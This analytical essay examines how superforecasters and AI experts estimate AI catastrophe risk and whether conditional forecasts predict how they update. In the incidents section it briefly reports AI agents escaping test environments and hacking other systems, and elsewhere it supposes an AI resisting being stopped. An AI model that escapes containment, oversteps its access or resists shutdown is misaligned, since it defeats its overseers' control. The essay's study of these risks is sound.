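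The two groups also disagree about how likely this persuasion is. The concerned group gives superforecasters a 30% chance of reaching 5%, while the skeptics give a 5% chance. A single consistent forecaster now at 0.38% could give at most a 7.6% chance of later being at 5% or higher. That limit doesn't strictly apply to a group's median, but it shows why the skeptics' 5% chance is already fairly high.

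### Faster progress than forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares predictions with outcomes for the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. AI had improved faster than both groups expected, and superforecasters had underestimated its progress more.

| What happened | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
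|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that superforecasters did. That is some reason to trust the experts more about the pace of AI, though the four results are too closely related to count as four separate tests. It is much weaker evidence about who is right on extinction. Across all the resolved questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and accuracy had essentially no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risk. Individual forecasters in both groups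 were also no more accurate than a simple rule predicting no change.

Superforecasters do seem to have taken the surprise into account. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In mid-2025 the institute asked them how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. It repeated the question nine months later, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

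The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, which cut the gap between them by about half. Months of argument in 2022 and 2023 had not brought the two groups comparably closer on extinction. Still, 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than experts did. For example, their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, while the experts' was 2030.

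AI could have a bigger impact without being more dangerous. In the same survey, about 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to be positive. The panel did not repeat the extinction question from 2022, so its results don't show whether being surprised by AI progress changed anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

The closest thing to a newer risk estimate comes from the panel's survey of May and June 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In 2022, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The two groups had different experts, so this comparison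 could easily miss a small change, but it shows no sign of a sharp rise.

Estimates among people chosen for their concern about existential risk also appear to have changed little. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on the subject gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. That matches the concerned group's starting figure in 2023, although the summit's question was broader. Critics on the EA Forum pointed out that the organisers had drawn many of the guests from one circle of like-minded people.

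Long-run estimates may have stayed so steady through several years of surprising progress partly because the skeptics of 2023 already expected powerful AI. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. Earlier arrival doesn't resolve the skeptics' main objections: killing everyone is hard, many things would have to go wrong, and people would respond to the danger.

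Faster progress should still have some effect on forecasts. The LEAP experts consider catastrophe five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. If an expert considers only those two possibilities and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, their forecast of catastrophe should rise from 3.6% to 5.2%. That change is modest, but later surveys could detect it if the same people answer again.

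### The mathematics question

The 2023 study also asked participants to forecast whether, by 2030, an AI system would be responsible for solving one of the open Millennium Prize problems, one of the open problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. The question resolves yes only if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers agrees that prompts to an AI system produced the key pieces of the solution. Skeptics thought this more likely (20%) than the concerned group did (10%).

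LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put a similar question to 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public in August and September 2025, asking whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

But the 2023 participants predicted that such a result would hardly change their view of the danger. The skeptics' median risk estimate was 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no. The concerned group's was 20% after a yes and 23.75% after a no, so a yes would make them slightly less worried. These were ten-minute forecasts without detailed reasons. Perhaps some participants pictured a powerful but obedient research tool, which would be mildly reassuring. A participant who became much more alarmed after such a solution would be contradicting these answers.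 The change might be justified, since the participant may not have imagined what else AI could do by then, but it would need explaining.

### Incidents that nearly fit the questions

Actual incidents have been hard to match to the study's wording. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Autonomous hacking is one of the behaviours that count towards the question about a power-seeking shutdown. But the question also requires the developers to respond by trying to disable or destroy the system itself, and ending a test or repairing the test environment would probably not be enough.

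The other thresholds are further from being met. Hacking alone doesn't demonstrate all three abilities in the METR question. The study also asked about a destructive AI incident, which counts only if it causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. A separate question on cyberattacks requires AI to play a part in at least half of the ten costliest attacks before 2030, and a security breach to kill or injure at least a hundred people. If all that happened, the concerned group's median would be 21%, the same as if it didn't, and the skeptics' would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%.

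The study never asked about this exact event, so a participant who is unmoved by the agents' escape is not necessarily going back on a prediction, and neither is one who becomes much more worried. Predictions would have been most useful for an event like this, because real incidents often meet only half of a definition, and people can then decide afterwards whether that half was the important one.

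In the 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that this didn't count because the models had already been released.

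Forecasters now expect harmful incidents, which limits how far such incidents should move them. In 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while experts gave 62%. Such an event by 2031 would be more of a surprise. Superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen by then if it happens by 2050, or about 17.5% overall.

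Under the rule on expected updates, an event with a 70% chance can multiply a consistent person's risk estimate by at most about 1.4, and one with a 17.5% chance by at most about 5.7. So a superforecaster with these expectations can't consistently plan to become ten times as worried just because such an event has happened. The details could still justify a larger change, such as if the AI acted on its own and resisted being stopped. Most forecasters expected the harm to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, so incidents of that kind would be less surprising.

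### Whether writing predictions down helps

LEAP forecasters read Anthropic's 2026 decision to withhold its Mythos model in opposite ways. Some took it as proof that dangerous abilities had arrived and that governments would soon step in. Others thought the company's restraint made government action less necessary. Both groups could cite the decision in support of the view they already held about regulation. Neither reading is unreasonable, which is why Yudkowsky's warning about witch trials is hard to apply to a single case. A forecaster is at fault only if they would also have treated a full release as support for the same conclusion.

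A forecast made in advance can expose that fault. It can also uncover gaps in someone's thinking, as it did for the skeptic who expected only upward changes. But the 2023 answers were not very stable. One question, for example, asked participants to suppose that AI had caused two increasingly destructive incidents. The concerned group's median risk estimate in that case was 37% when they had ten minutes to think, and 17% when they had an hour. Rosenberg and colleagues also discarded thirteen forecasts, about 2% of the total, for being logically incoherent. Little is known about how accurate conditional forecasts of this kind are, and most can never be scored because the event they assume doesn't happen.

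People can interpret a scenario differently even when it is carefully worded. The Forecasting Research Institute describes LEAP's slow-progress scenario as a world in which AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. A critic on the EA Forum thought the slow scenario in an earlier LEAP survey described something close to artificial general intelligence. Two people with those interpretations could give different conditional forecasts but react identically if the scenario came true. Some of the disagreement in their forecasts may therefore disappear once an actual event occurs.

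People can also disagree about what test results imply. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey in which eight experts and ten superforecasters considered several hypothetical measurements of AI's ability to automate its own research and predicted the social effects. METR ran the survey with the Forecasting Research Institute because people still disagreed strongly about what such measurements would imply.

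Written predictions would be more useful if they included the reasons for each expected change and what would count as a partial yes. The same people would also need to give new estimates soon after an incident, before they learn how others reacted. In LEAP, several hundred forecasters answered the same question again after nine months. If they did the same with conditional forecasts of catastrophe, researchers could compare each person's predicted change with the actual one.
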